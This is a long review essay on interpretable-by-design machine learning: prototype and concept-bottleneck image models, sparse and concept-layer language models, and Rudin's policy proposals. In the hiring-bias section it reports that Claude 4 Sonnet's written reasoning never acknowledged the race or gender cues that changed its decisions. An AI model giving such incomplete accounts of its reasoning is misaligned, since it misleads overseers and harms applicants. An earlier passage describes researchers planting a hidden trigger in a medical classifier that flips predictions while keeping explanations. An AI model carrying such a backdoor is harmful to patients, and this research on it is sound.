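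Both problems have partial remedies. Training on deliberately perturbed photographs cut the success rate of the noise attack from 99.5% to 34%, but accuracy fell from 75.8% to 56.3%. Compressing random training photographs from every species avoided such a large loss. Accuracy was then about 75–78% on both compressed and uncompressed photographs, although the similarity scores still varied somewhat. But developers can only use this remedy if they already suspect that compression is causing a problem.

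*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations on 950 people. Participants who saw one ProtoPNet prediction at a time with its matching patches accepted 73% of the correct predictions and 54% of the wrong ones. For a related model that arranges prototypes in a decision tree, the correlation between the model's similarity scores and people's ratings was only 0.06. Participants also had to pick the correct prediction out of four, using only the explanations. On photographs that the model had classified correctly, they succeeded 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 71.2% with GradCAM, a heat map of the kind that Rudin criticises. When the model was wrong, GradCAM users did little better than chance.

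*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that people are unreliable at giving fine-grained ratings of vague ideas like similarity, and that the study hid the activation values the model uses. Jacovi and Goldberg would add that the study measures plausibility. These are reasonable objections to using the study as a test of faithfulness. But ProtoPNet's whole explanation is that one thing resembles another, and a person who can't see the resemblance hasn't learned much about the decision.

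In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) took a newer prototype network, ProtoViT, and replaced its bird prototypes with the closest patches they could find in photographs of cars. After a little more training, the network still classified 85.7% of birds correctly, compared with 87.2% before. In a larger version of the network, the main evidence for identifying one bird was that its eye resembled a headlight.

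Anyone who looked at these explanations would notice the cars. Prototypes taken from birds of the wrong species would be much harder to notice, and the network scored 85.6% with those. Accuracy hardly depended on whether the prototypes made sense, so high accuracy is no evidence that they do.

Baniecki and Biecek also planted a hidden trigger in a different prototype network, which classifies skin lesions as benign or malignant. They trained the network to change its prediction but keep nearly the same explanation when a small patch appeared in the corner of an image. In their most successful test, the patch reversed 91% of the network's predictions. They think concept bottlenecks would be harder to manipulate, because people can compare a named concept with the image, but they did not test this.

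### Concept scores that carry unnamed information

Concept bottlenecks have a problem called leakage, in which concept scores carry information about the answer that isn't part of the concept. Suppose a dataset is half cardinals and half summer tanagers, all with red wings. Knowing that a bird in this dataset has red wings doesn't help identify its species. But if the network scores "red wing" at 0.95 for every cardinal and 0.85 for every tanager, the next layer can use the scores to separate the species perfectly, even though a person would read both scores as "yes".

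*CBM-Bench* (2026) measures the leakage of a concept as

max(0, I(ĉ, y)/H(y) − I(c, y)/H(y))

where c is the true concept, ĉ is the network's score for it and y is the answer. I is the amount of information that one carries about the other, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the answer. In the example, the true concept carries 0 bits, the score carries 1 bit and the uncertainty is 1 bit, so the leakage is 1, the maximum.

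*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a test in which the concept labels are shuffled among the training images, making them meaningless, and the model is retrained. If a model relies on its concepts, its accuracy should fall to chance. Models that round each concept to yes or no did fall to chance or near it. LF-CBM, which uses continuous scores, remained almost as accurate as with the true labels, so its accuracy depended little on the concepts' names.

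Rounding doesn't always help, though. Eight yes-or-no answers are enough to give each of 200 species its own code, and the CUB models have 112. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same labels, by majority vote. If most crows had black wings, they labelled every crow as having black wings, including any whose wings were out of sight. A network can therefore predict the concepts very accurately by identifying the species first and then outputting that species' labels.

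Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found strong evidence of this. They trained classifiers on the concepts that annotators had recorded for each photograph, without the photograph. The best one named the right species 37.5% of the time, whereas widely used concept models score over 70%. That leaves a large gap to explain, although 37.5% isn't a strict limit. The annotations are noisy because only one person labelled each photograph, and an image can show gradations that a yes-or-no label misses.

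They then looked for the source of the extra accuracy. When the concept scores came from an ordinary network, a simple classifier could identify the species from them 72% of the time. When they restricted each score to a patch 33 pixels wide, this fell to 43%, close to what the annotations support. Most of the extra information had apparently come from outside any one small patch. Training the restricted network to predict species as well as concepts raised species accuracy to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90% to 71%.

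Even the restricted network often used the wrong part of the image. With one set of labels per species, its strongest evidence for a concept about the body was near the body only 18% of the time. It tended to use the head instead, which is a good guide to the species. Labels for individual photographs raised the 18% figure to 46%.

They also tested a popular variant, the concept embedding model, which represents each concept with a list of numbers as well as a score. Blurring the relevant part of the bird lowered the concept's score by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, but changed the predicted species in 19% of cases. The concept scores would have done little to explain why the prediction changed. Correcting the scores also becomes unreliable, because if the network has learned to treat "curved beak" as a sign of a particular species, a person who corrects that score after looking at the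 beak gives the network information they didn't intend to give.

Some researchers defend leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that some models let information bypass the concepts, and that preventing this can make them much less accurate. Saralajew and colleagues agree that leakage can be harmless or even necessary when the list of concepts is incomplete, but they want developers to identify the source of the extra accuracy before crediting it to the concepts. I see no problem with leakage in a bird guide, but a doctor would need to know which part of a diagnosis the named concepts don't explain.

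A low leakage score also does not show that a model uses its concepts to reach its answer. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a score of 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck and 0.002 for a model called ECBM. ECBM's score is lower because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts.

### Repairs and medical images

Rudin's collaborators have tried to make prototypes less ambiguous. A single patch of blue wing could stand for the colour, the shape or the texture. In *This Looks Like Those*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023) illustrate each prototype with several patches, which makes it easier to guess what the prototype stands for. If the patches share only a shade of blue, the reader can infer that the colour matters, although that inference still needs testing. The paper reports that networks with this change are about as accurate on standard datasets as those without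 it.

In medicine, the group has combined prototypes with named concepts. In *Interpretable Mammographic Image Classification using Case-Based Reasoning and Deep Learning*, Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) describe a network that compares a mammogram with prototypical patches to detect features that radiologists look for, then uses those features to predict whether a growth is malignant. They say that inherently interpretable networks can equal or exceed the accuracy of black boxes. A radiologist who disagrees about a feature can see where the disagreement starts, which would not be possible with a single risk score.

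Among the group's more recent papers, *This EEG Looks Like These EEGs* (2025) applies the approach to signs of epilepsy in recordings of brain activity, and *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) is about letting people edit prototype networks in real time. Editing would help a doctor who spots a prototype based on a scanner's label, but it would not have helped with the JPEG files, where every prototype looked fine.

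Hoffmann and colleagues expect such hidden faults to matter more in medicine than in bird photographs, because people are worse at judging what ought to look alike in a scan. Tests with doctors are therefore more informative than tests with online volunteers, but they need careful design. In *A domain knowledge-based interpretable deep learning system*, nine radiologists assessed breast ultrasound images, then reassessed them after seeing the model's matched prototypes together with its estimated risk of malignancy. Any change of mind could therefore have come from the prototypes, the risk estimate or simply a second look.

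### Checking the layers underneath

Researchers found most of these faults by blurring parts of the birds in images, compressing photographs or shuffling labels and checking how the scores changed, without reverse engineering the models. An early study, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), used heat maps and found that predictions of concepts such as leg colour drew on the whole bird. Heat maps are a post-hoc method of the kind Rudin distrusts, but here they helped expose a fault in a supposedly interpretable model.

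Tests like these find only the faults that somebody thought to look for. Hoffmann and colleagues knew about the JPEG compression because they had put it there, but a hospital that didn't know its scanners differed would have no reason to run that test. Examining the network's internals could help in such cases. If researchers could trace the score for "bone spur" back through the layers, as Olah's group traced the car neuron to windows and wheels, they might find a shortcut that nobody had suspected.

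*Mammo-FM* (2025) describes a network that predicts breast cancer risk from medical images. Researchers ablated its neurons to measure each one's effect on the prediction. In one high-risk case, the most influential neuron responded to a mass in the left breast, and ablating it also weakened the match between the image and the sentence about that mass in the radiologist's report. This is better evidence than a heat map alone, but one well-chosen case doesn't show that the other neurons respond to equally relevant features.

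Tools for looking inside image networks have their own weaknesses. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that a feature's strongest example images may look coherent even if the feature has no effect on the network's behaviour. Prototypes can mislead people in much the same way. *Concept-SAE* (2025) notes that researchers have mostly used sparse autoencoders to observe image networks, which gives them little ability to test a particular named concept.

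The two approaches can also be combined. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) proposes building the bottleneck from features that mechanistic methods find in a network, instead of from a list people wrote in advance. That might reduce the mismatch between a doctor's concepts and the network's, but people would still have to name the features, and a wrong name would be as misleading as it is for a concept.

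## Language models trained to be readable

A bird classifier chooses among 200 species, so its designers can list the relevant concepts in advance. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, on any subject that people write about. Designers have therefore also tried constraining other properties, such as how many neurons can be strongly active at once or how many weights can differ from zero. Mechanistic interpretability researchers created several of these designs because they wanted networks that were easier to reverse engineer.

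### Neurons that compete

In 2022, researchers at Anthropic replaced the function that turns a neuron's total into its activation. Normally the result depends on that neuron alone, but in a layer of softmax linear units the neurons compete. If u is the list of their totals, their activations are

u × softmax(u)

where softmax converts the totals into shares that add up to 1 and gives most to the largest. With totals of 4, 1, 1 and 0, the shares are about 0.89, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.02, so the activations are 3.58, 0.04, 0.04 and 0. The strongest neuron had four times the total of its nearest rivals and ends up about 80 times as active.

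Barez and colleagues report that more neurons then stood for a single recognisable concept. But the suppressed neurons still mixed many features at very low strengths, and a later step that rescales activations could amplify those features again. A researcher who read only the most active neurons would miss them. Barez and colleagues take this as a reason to constrain the whole network, since constraining one part may only move the mixing to another.

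### Keeping one weight in a thousand

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code with such a constraint on every weight matrix. After each training step, their algorithm kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. It tightened this limit gradually, until the sparsest models kept about 1 weight in 1,000. A milder limit on activations left about 1 in 4 nonzero.

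A neuron with only a few nonzero weights can read from and write to only a few of the channels, the numbers that carry information between layers. Training therefore can't easily spread one concept across many channels.

The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing some code. One is to choose between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. Another is to choose between ".add" and "+=" after a variable's name, depending on whether the variable started as a set or a string.

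For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it. An algorithm learned an on-off switch for every neuron and channel, fixed the switched-off ones at their average activation, and minimised the number left on. Neurons and channels are much finer units than the whole attention heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit for Mary and John. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right answer a typical probability of about 86%.

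Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in dense models (ordinary ones, with few zero weights) that predicted code equally well. Switching off only a task's circuit severely damaged performance on that task, so the circuit was necessary for it.

Making a model sparser without changing its size shrank its circuits but made it worse at predicting code. Enlarging the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made its circuits smaller and its predictions better, probably because there were more possible positions for each nonzero weight.

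### Closing a quotation mark

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes (neurons and channels) and 9 connections, few enough to describe completely:

1. Two neurons in an early layer respond to the token that opens the string. One has a positive activation for either kind of quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark.
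3. The head copies the second neuron's signal from there. A positive value makes the model close with a double mark, and a negative value with a single one.

The main components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and this circuit uses 9 of them. The other 32 presumably serve different purposes. Only some of the nodes kept the same meaning across all the training data.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues interpreted three circuits this way, and each took about a day of a researcher's time. They deleted leftover parts by hand and checked their descriptions with activation patching.

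### Counting brackets

Another circuit determines whether a list closes with "]" or, if the list is inside another list, with "]]". Some channels detect open brackets. An attention head averages their signal over all the tokens so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list.

Averaging is a poor way to count. In the invented example below, each open bracket scores 1, every other token scores 0, and the model writes "]]" if the average is above 0.15.

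| Code so far | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Model writes | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short simple list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | ] | ] |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | ]] | ]] |
| Simple list after a comment containing "[" | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | ]] | ] |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | ] | ]] |

The researchers predicted from the circuit that stray brackets and long lists would cause these errors, and both did. The long lists caused errors in the pruned circuit, the full model, and dense models of similar ability.

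This is among the best evidence that examining a network's parts can reveal something its ordinary behaviour doesn't. A surrogate fitted to the model's answers on short lists might have counted brackets correctly and not revealed the problem with long ones. The dense models' failures suggest that they average too, although they could make the same mistake for another reason.

The tidy account covers six channels, which have 283 connections to the rest of the model, but omits another 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, with 1,217 more connections. In a few places the researchers also merged parts that seemed redundant, which they admit can hide superposition.

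They were less sure about their third circuit, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string. One attention head seems to copy the variable's name to the place where the code sets its type, and a later head uses the name to find that place again. They thought both this circuit and the bracket counter would be hard to trace for someone who didn't already know which task to examine. That is a serious limitation if the aim is to find a dangerous rule that nobody suspects.

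### The price of sparse weights

According to Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. The 16-fold difference in circuit size is therefore between models that are equally able but need very different amounts of computing power. With the same computing power, the sparse model would be much worse, so Rudin's premise that readability need not reduce accuracy fails here, at least with current methods. Some of the extra computing power may be avoidable, since many neurons stop working during training and the software could make better use of the zeros.

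The team also found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think models trained this way are "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". They would still like to build sparse models about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and then look for the same patterns in larger networks. They acknowledge that very capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, as Hendrycks and Hiscott expect.

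An option that takes less compute is to restrict attention alone. Barez and colleagues describe research in which an existing language model was fine-tuned until each attention head drew on only a few tokens, with little loss of performance. This also simplified the model's attribution graphs. But the method shows only which tokens each head draws on, and the network's weights remain as dense as before.

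### Testing weights one at a time

The circuits explain what a weight does in a chosen task, but the weight may do something else elsewhere. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether they could briefly describe when a weight matters across all kinds of text.

They removed one weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 candidate rules for each weight, such as "the current token is a number from 200 upwards". They scored each rule by

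min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

When removing a weight raises the loss, recovery is the share of that rise that disappears if the weight is restored only where the rule applies. Inverse is the share that disappears if the weight is restored everywhere else. For example, if removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010 and restoring it where the rule applies cuts that rise to 0.0001, recovery is 0.9. If inverse is 0.1, the score is also 0.9. A rule needed a score of at least 0.75 to pass and could apply to no more than half of all tokens.

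They tested OpenAI's sparse model, two models from Drori (2026) trained on simple stories, and the small dense model Pythia-70m. The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights with a rule that passed.

| Model | On the text used to write the rule | On new text | Reliably, across ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
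| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The contrast between sparse and dense models is convincing, particularly under the strictest test. The absolute numbers are less encouraging, because about 85–90% of the sparse models' nonzero weights had no reliable short description. The figures improve to roughly a quarter for the weights with the largest effects. Even a successful rule identifies only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

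Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say that Drori's sparse model loses less ability than a fully sparse one because it joins a sparse core to a dense output layer. The dense layer converts the core's activations into scores for words. It may reintroduce a problem that Anthropic's researchers found in their tiny model, where some strong connections to words were misleading because they served no useful function.

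### Bridges to ordinary models

Since nobody is likely to train a leading model with sparse weights, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the two side by side, with "bridges" between them before each attention step and each layer of neurons. Each bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back.

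Training rewarded accurate translation in both directions. It also rewarded hybrid runs, which started in one model and switched to the other partway through, for matching the original dense model's predictions.

In one test, the researchers gave both models a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of mark to "single" and used a bridge to carry the change into the dense model, which then became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In another test, they changed the signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon. This moved the dense model's prediction in the expected direction, but less strongly.

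The bridges make the readable model a surrogate for another model. The researchers point out that each bridge can be seen as a sparse autoencoder whose features are the sparse model's activations. This surrogate includes a readable version of the attention heads, which the replacement models used in circuit tracing lack, but it too could reach matching activations by different steps. Successful interventions make this less likely, but only for the two signals the researchers tested.

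The team suggests training bridged models on narrow sets of text, for example about deception, because imitating a leading model on everything would cost too much. This might be practical, but it would leave the explanation untested on anything outside those sets.

### Named concepts and word senses

Other designs try to make a language model's internal vocabulary readable and leave its weights alone. In their survey of readable designs, Gao, Meng and colleagues describe several:

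- Backpack models give each word a set of vectors for its different senses, so "bank" might have one for money and one for rivers. The model predicts the next word from a weighted sum of these vectors. A reader can see which senses counted, but not how the network chose the weights.
- Codebook features force the activations at a layer to be combinations of a few entries from a fixed list. The entries often turn out to be recognisable, but people have to name them afterwards, as with a sparse autoencoder.
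- CB-LLM predicts through named concepts, with a second, unnamed path for everything the concepts miss. Training tries to remove information about the named concepts from the second path.

CB-LLM has a second path because no list of concepts covers everything people write about. Gao, Meng and colleagues accept that such paths trade some faithfulness for ability, but still count these models as interpretable by design.

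### How Steerling-8B divides up a prediction

The largest attempt of this kind comes from Guide Labs, a company that promotes models designed to be understood. Its chief executive, Julius Adebayo, argues in *Interpretable Intelligence* (2024) that reverse engineering has produced plausible-looking explanations but not systems that people can reliably steer. In its February release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), the company claims to have made the first model that can trace any token it writes to the prompt, to understandable concepts and to its training data.

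Steerling has about 8 billion parameters, and the company trained it on 1.35 trillion tokens. It writes text in blocks of 64 tokens, starting with a block of blanks and filling them in. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the company's technical report, describe a concept layer just before the output. It splits the network's final activations h into

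h = k + u + ε

where k is a sum of vectors for named concepts, u is a sum of vectors for unnamed ones, and ε is whatever is left over. There are more than 33,000 named concepts and three times as many unnamed. At most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts can contribute at each position. The output layer works by simple multiplication and addition, so the score for each possible token splits into the same three parts.

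The company reports a "concept contribution" of 87.6%. It calculates this by ignoring the signs of the three parts and dividing the named and unnamed parts by the total:

(|named| + |unnamed|) / (|named| + |unnamed| + |leftover|)

For a token that gets 1.5 points from named concepts, 3.0 from unnamed ones and 0.5 from the leftover, the figure is 90%, although named concepts supply only 30% of the score. The reported 87.6% also includes unnamed concepts, so the share that passes through named concepts could be far smaller.

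Ignoring the signs can also hide cancellation. If named concepts add 3 points, unnamed ones subtract 3 and the leftover adds 1, the formula gives 86%, even though the leftover alone would produce the same final score of 1.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues emphasise that the split is exact, but it would be exact however bad the vectors were, because the leftover makes up the difference, as the error terms do in circuit tracing. The concepts affect the model's output because training randomly drops part of the leftover, so the model can't rely on it. The team tried removing the leftover altogether, but kept it because the model lost too much ability without it.

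### What Guide Labs means by interpretable

The technical report defines a model as inherently interpretable only for a particular kind of explanation, with a permitted error and a minimum coverage that somebody has to choose. For concepts, the definition requires that:

- the concepts take part in computing the output
- the explanation predicts, within the permitted error, how the output would change if someone changed a concept
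- training has prepared the model for such changes
- the labels accurately describe what the concepts stand for
- the concepts account for at least the minimum share of the prediction, and the developers report the rest.

This definition is precise enough to test, which is an improvement on calling a whole model interpretable. It is also much narrower than Rudin's idea of a model people can follow. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues say they don't claim the entire model is understandable. A reader can learn that a concept labelled "football" raised the score of the word "goal" but, as with the image models, can't learn how the layers below activated that concept.

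The labels are a weaker point than the arithmetic. An automatic system took tags from millions of documents, merged them into the list of concepts and labelled the training text. In a pilot study, people rated how well names fitted the words most associated with each concept, giving machine-written names 3.98 out of 5 and human-written ones 3.50. These ratings support the names as descriptions of the words, but the model might also use a concept for something else. The report mentions that a "sports" concept could carry hidden information about gender, which is the same leakage problem that image models have.

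A forum post titled *Steerling-8B*, like the announcement, objected that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable without those concepts driving its decisions. The objection goes too far for the last step, because each concept's vector adds directly to the output scores. But it holds for the earlier steps, since the network could reach a decision in some other way and activate suitable concepts afterwards.

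### Tracing words and training data

Steerling's explanations of which words in the prompt mattered have an advantage because Steerling, unlike an ordinary model, was trained to fill in blanks in sentences. However, the method that scores the words uses both blanks and mixtures partway between a blank and a word, and the mixtures did not occur in training.

The claim about training data needs more qualification, because the word "trace" in the announcement suggests more than the company's software does. The software searches an index of about 11 billion passages for ones that resemble the model's output. A different model produced the index, so the software must first translate Steerling's activations into that model's terms. The technical report says that this measures similarity, not cause. A passage could closely resemble the output without having influenced it, and one that did influence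 it might look quite different.

### Steerling's ability and its response to correction

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues compare Steerling with open models of similar size, which were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The table gives average scores on seven benchmarks before instruction training and on a different set of six afterwards.

| Model | Before instruction training | After |
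|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The company calls this competitive for the computing power used. This is fair for the first column, but after instruction training Steerling is about 18 to 22 points behind the three strongest models. These comparisons also can't show how much interpretability lowers performance, because the models differ in their data and design.

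A better test compares otherwise identical models with and without the concept layer. The company trained such pairs at small sizes and concluded that the layer reduces performance by a small amount that doesn't grow with scale. But the concept layer made up most of the parameters in the smallest models and only 4% in Steerling, so the trend is hard to extrapolate. Based on the small models, the predicted loss for Steerling was 2.61. The actual loss was 2.72, which means Steerling typically gave the right token about 10% less probability than expected.

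The company also says that its measures of interpretability improve as models grow, and they did improve across the small models. But in the final third of Steerling's training, the overlap between named and unnamed concepts rose sharply, and the team had to change the training method to reduce it.

If the concepts work as labelled, people should be able to correct the model by adjusting them. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) proposes fixing harmful outputs by finding and suppressing the concepts behind them. In the company's own tests, about a third of the less common concepts never activated in an early version, however strongly the researchers pushed them. Further training on such pushes improved the results. The improved model scored 1.148 on a scale up to 2 that combines fluency with the presence of the intended concept, while naming the concept in the prompt had scored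 1.156 with the earlier version.

An outside test of Steerling had worse results. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave it descriptions of patients and checked whether it recognised those who needed urgent care. On the cases written by doctors, their best adjustment of hazard-related concepts corrected 17 of 85 missed emergencies but undid 25 of 47 correct detections. Adjusting random concepts did about as well. They also steered an ordinary model, Qwen 2.5 7B, along a direction computed from its activations, which corrected 19 of 79 missed emergencies and undid 4 of 65 correct detections.

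Steerling was poorly suited to the test, and had recognised only 51 of the 144 emergencies to begin with. Basu and colleagues describe its concepts as medical, but the company drew them from web pages, code, mathematics and academic writing, so the list may lack the distinctions that triage needs. Still, a doctor who changed a concept to improve an answer would often have made it worse. The simulated corrections to knee X-ray gradings worked much better, probably because that model had only ten concepts, all directly relevant.

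### Weights, neurons, concepts and data

The designs make different things readable, so they suit different questions.

| Design | What people can read | What stays hard to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax linear units | The most active neurons | Features at low strength in other neurons |
| Weight-sparse transformers | Some circuits, down to single weights | Most individual weights, and larger models |
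| Bridged sparse models | Circuits in a sparse surrogate | Whether the dense model uses the same steps |
| Backpack models | The senses of words behind a prediction | How the model weighs the senses |
| Steerling's concept layer | Named concepts that raise or lower a score | Unnamed concepts, the leftover and all earlier layers |
| Steerling's data search | Training passages similar to the output | Which passages influenced it |

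An engineer who wants to know when a model will fail needs something like the bracket circuit, because the names of active concepts would not have revealed the averaging. Someone affected by a decision may care more about which concepts influenced it, provided the labels are right.

In principle, a developer could put Steerling's concept layer on top of a network with sparse weights, so that people could also trace how a concept became active. Steerling's main training run took about 21 days on 320 processors. If sparse weights multiplied the computation needed by 100, the low end of OpenAI's estimate for its small code models, the run would take nearly six years on the same processors.

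## High-stakes uses where no interpretable model is available

Rudin's advice to use an interpretable model helps only where somebody can build a good one. She has suggested two rules that would turn the advice into policy, and their effect also depends on whether such a model exists.

### A mandate and a duty to report

Under Rudin's main proposal, nobody could deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A company that sold a black box when such a model existed would be accountable, and Rudin suggests treating the sale as a form of false advertising. Rivals and academics would then have a reason to look for the simpler model, whereas the seller usually has no reason to look for it.

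Companies that charge for each prediction could lose most of their profits. Rudin proposes paying developers a lump sum and releasing the model to the public, though she concedes that a mandate applied too broadly could drive companies away from useful work. The journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril, quoted at length in Guillaud's *Interprétable plutôt qu'explicable* (2026), thinks lawmakers could easily impose such a rule where performance is equal. He says the obstacle is commercial, because nobody will pay for a few conditions that people can apply in their heads.

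The weaker proposal would require an organisation introducing a black box to report how accurately interpretable methods perform, so that others could judge whether the extra accuracy is worth the opacity. This would also make organisations try those methods, which many never do. A seller could comply by fitting a poor linear model and reporting a wide gap in accuracy. Rudin expects the risk of criticism to discourage this, but critics would need the data to prove that the linear model was poor, and loan and patient records are usually private.

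The mandate applies only if the two models perform equally well, and that is hard to establish. Suppose a lender tests a model on 2,000 past applicants and it is wrong about 20% of them. The margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 2,000) ≈ 0.018

or about 1.8 percentage points. The test couldn't reliably separate this model from one that is wrong about 21% of applicants, although comparing the two models applicant by applicant would narrow the margin. If a regulator has to prove that the models are equal, the lender keeps its black box. If the lender has to prove that the black box is better, it has to switch. Rudin wants the onus to fall on the companies.

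### A credit score, a scan and a job application

Credit scores are the easiest of these cases for the mandate because the data are tabular and noisy, and interpretable models often perform nearly as well as black boxes on such data. Rudin herself says only that the mandate could "possibly" rule out the sale of opaque credit scores.

A lender might object that applicants would game a published score. Rudin replies that if people can game a score, it was probably badly designed. Someone who raises their score by paying off debts has also become a better credit risk. The reply is weaker for variables that only correlate with good credit, such as having a phone contract, since anyone can sign one. Dropping all such variables might make the score somewhat less accurate.

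For medical scans, the outcome depends on what counts as interpretable. Some prototype networks and concept bottleneck models are about as accurate as ordinary networks. If a regulator accepts a readable last step, a hospital might have to use one of these models, even though its earlier layers remain opaque. If the regulator requires that people can follow the whole path from pixels to diagnosis, these models don't qualify either, and there is no interpretable model to compare with the black box under the mandate. Rudin favours a broad definition that varies by field, which suggests that a readable last step would be enough.

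What the hospital uses the scan for also matters. In AIhub's August 2026 interview *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, Rudin says a black box can outline organs in medical images because a person can correct the outline afterwards. A doctor can see when the line cuts across a kidney, but no doctor can tell by looking at a mammogram that a predicted cancer risk of 3% should have been 6%.

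The mandate is weakest for a language model that screens job applications, which it would permit. In the same AIhub interview, Rudin says researchers can't yet build an interpretable large language model because they haven't worked out what "interpretable" would mean for one. A mandate needs some test of whether a model is interpretable, and none exists for language models. The readable designs that researchers have tried each expose only part of the model, and sparse weights increase the computation needed at least a hundredfold. The less anyone understands a type of model, the less likely the mandate is to restrict it, which is a slightly perverse result.

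However, an employer only needs some way to choose whom to interview, and a form that awards points for experience and qualifications could do that instead of a language model. It is hard to tell whether the form would perform as well as the model, because employers never find out how the people they rejected would have done in the job. The duty to report has the same problem, though it would at least make the employer try the form.

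### Editing race and gender out of a hiring model

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether language models treat job applicants equally and whether changing the models' activations could correct any bias. They took 111 real CVs from information technology, varied the names to signal race and gender, and asked each model whether to interview the applicant. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias, ranging from a short legal reminder to detailed principles of fair hiring.

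In simple prompts, the warnings kept the gaps in interview rates between groups close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these additions, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12 percentage points despite the same warnings. For one open model, Mistral Small, the racial gap rose from 2 points to 11.

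Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity in Meta's description of its culture caused the gap, but the gap remained after they removed that language. Asking three commercial models to reason before answering closed the gap in one setting, but adding the top-10% instruction brought it back.

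The models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. The researchers examined 63 CVs where Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed when only the applicant's apparent race or gender was changed, and its reasoning didn't acknowledge that difference in any of them.

They then edited the activations of four open models:

1. They ran each model on invented scenarios from another study and averaged its activations for each group. The difference between two groups' averages, after rescaling, gave a direction u for race and another for gender.
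2. They found b, the midpoint between the two groups along u.
3. While the model read an application, they moved its activations v to that midpoint, at every token and in every layer.

For a single direction, the edit is

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

If one group averages 4 along the direction and the other averages 2, then b is 3. Applicants at 3.8 and 2.1 both move to 3, so the model can no longer use that direction to tell them apart.

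The edit reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every test, and typically to less than 1. It also worked when the only hint of race in a CV was an alumni group, either from Howard or Morehouse (historically Black colleges) or from Georgetown or Emory. The researchers had computed the directions from other signals, so they seem to capture something broader than names. The edit presumably doesn't target only prestige or region, which a college can also suggest, because it came from data about race.

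As a side effect, the edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by less than half a point for two models, 1.1 points for a third and 3.7 for the smallest. An earlier version that set the activations along each direction to zero instead of the midpoint left some models unable to give valid answers. The study covered only two racial groups and two genders, and its prompts mostly lacked detailed job descriptions.

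This is good evidence that people can repair a model they don't understand. The directions came from simple averages, and nobody had to trace a circuit or find out why company details bring the bias back. The repair is useful to an employer, and warnings in the prompt had not fixed the bias.

The average gap between groups tells a rejected applicant very little. Suppose that, in 100 applications, changing the name turned five rejections into interviews and five interviews into rejections. The gap would be zero, yet ten outcomes would have depended on the name. An applicant who suspects this could ask the employer to run the same CV under another name, a black-box test that needs no access to activations. Neither this test nor an edit to the activations would show whether the model rejected them for a gap in employment, a missing qualification or the layout of the page.

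### Whether tested reliability is enough

Some philosophers and lawyers think the focus on explanations is a mistake, at least in medicine. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked, though they had good evidence that it did. Medicine has also adopted harmful treatments because the theory behind them sounded right. London therefore argued that well-tested accuracy should count for more than an explanation.

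Babic, Gerke and colleagues reached a similar view in *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care* (2021). Like Rudin, they distrust post-hoc explanations, which they think give doctors a false sense of understanding. But they want regulators to focus on evidence of safety and effectiveness, such as clinical trials, instead of requiring explanations.

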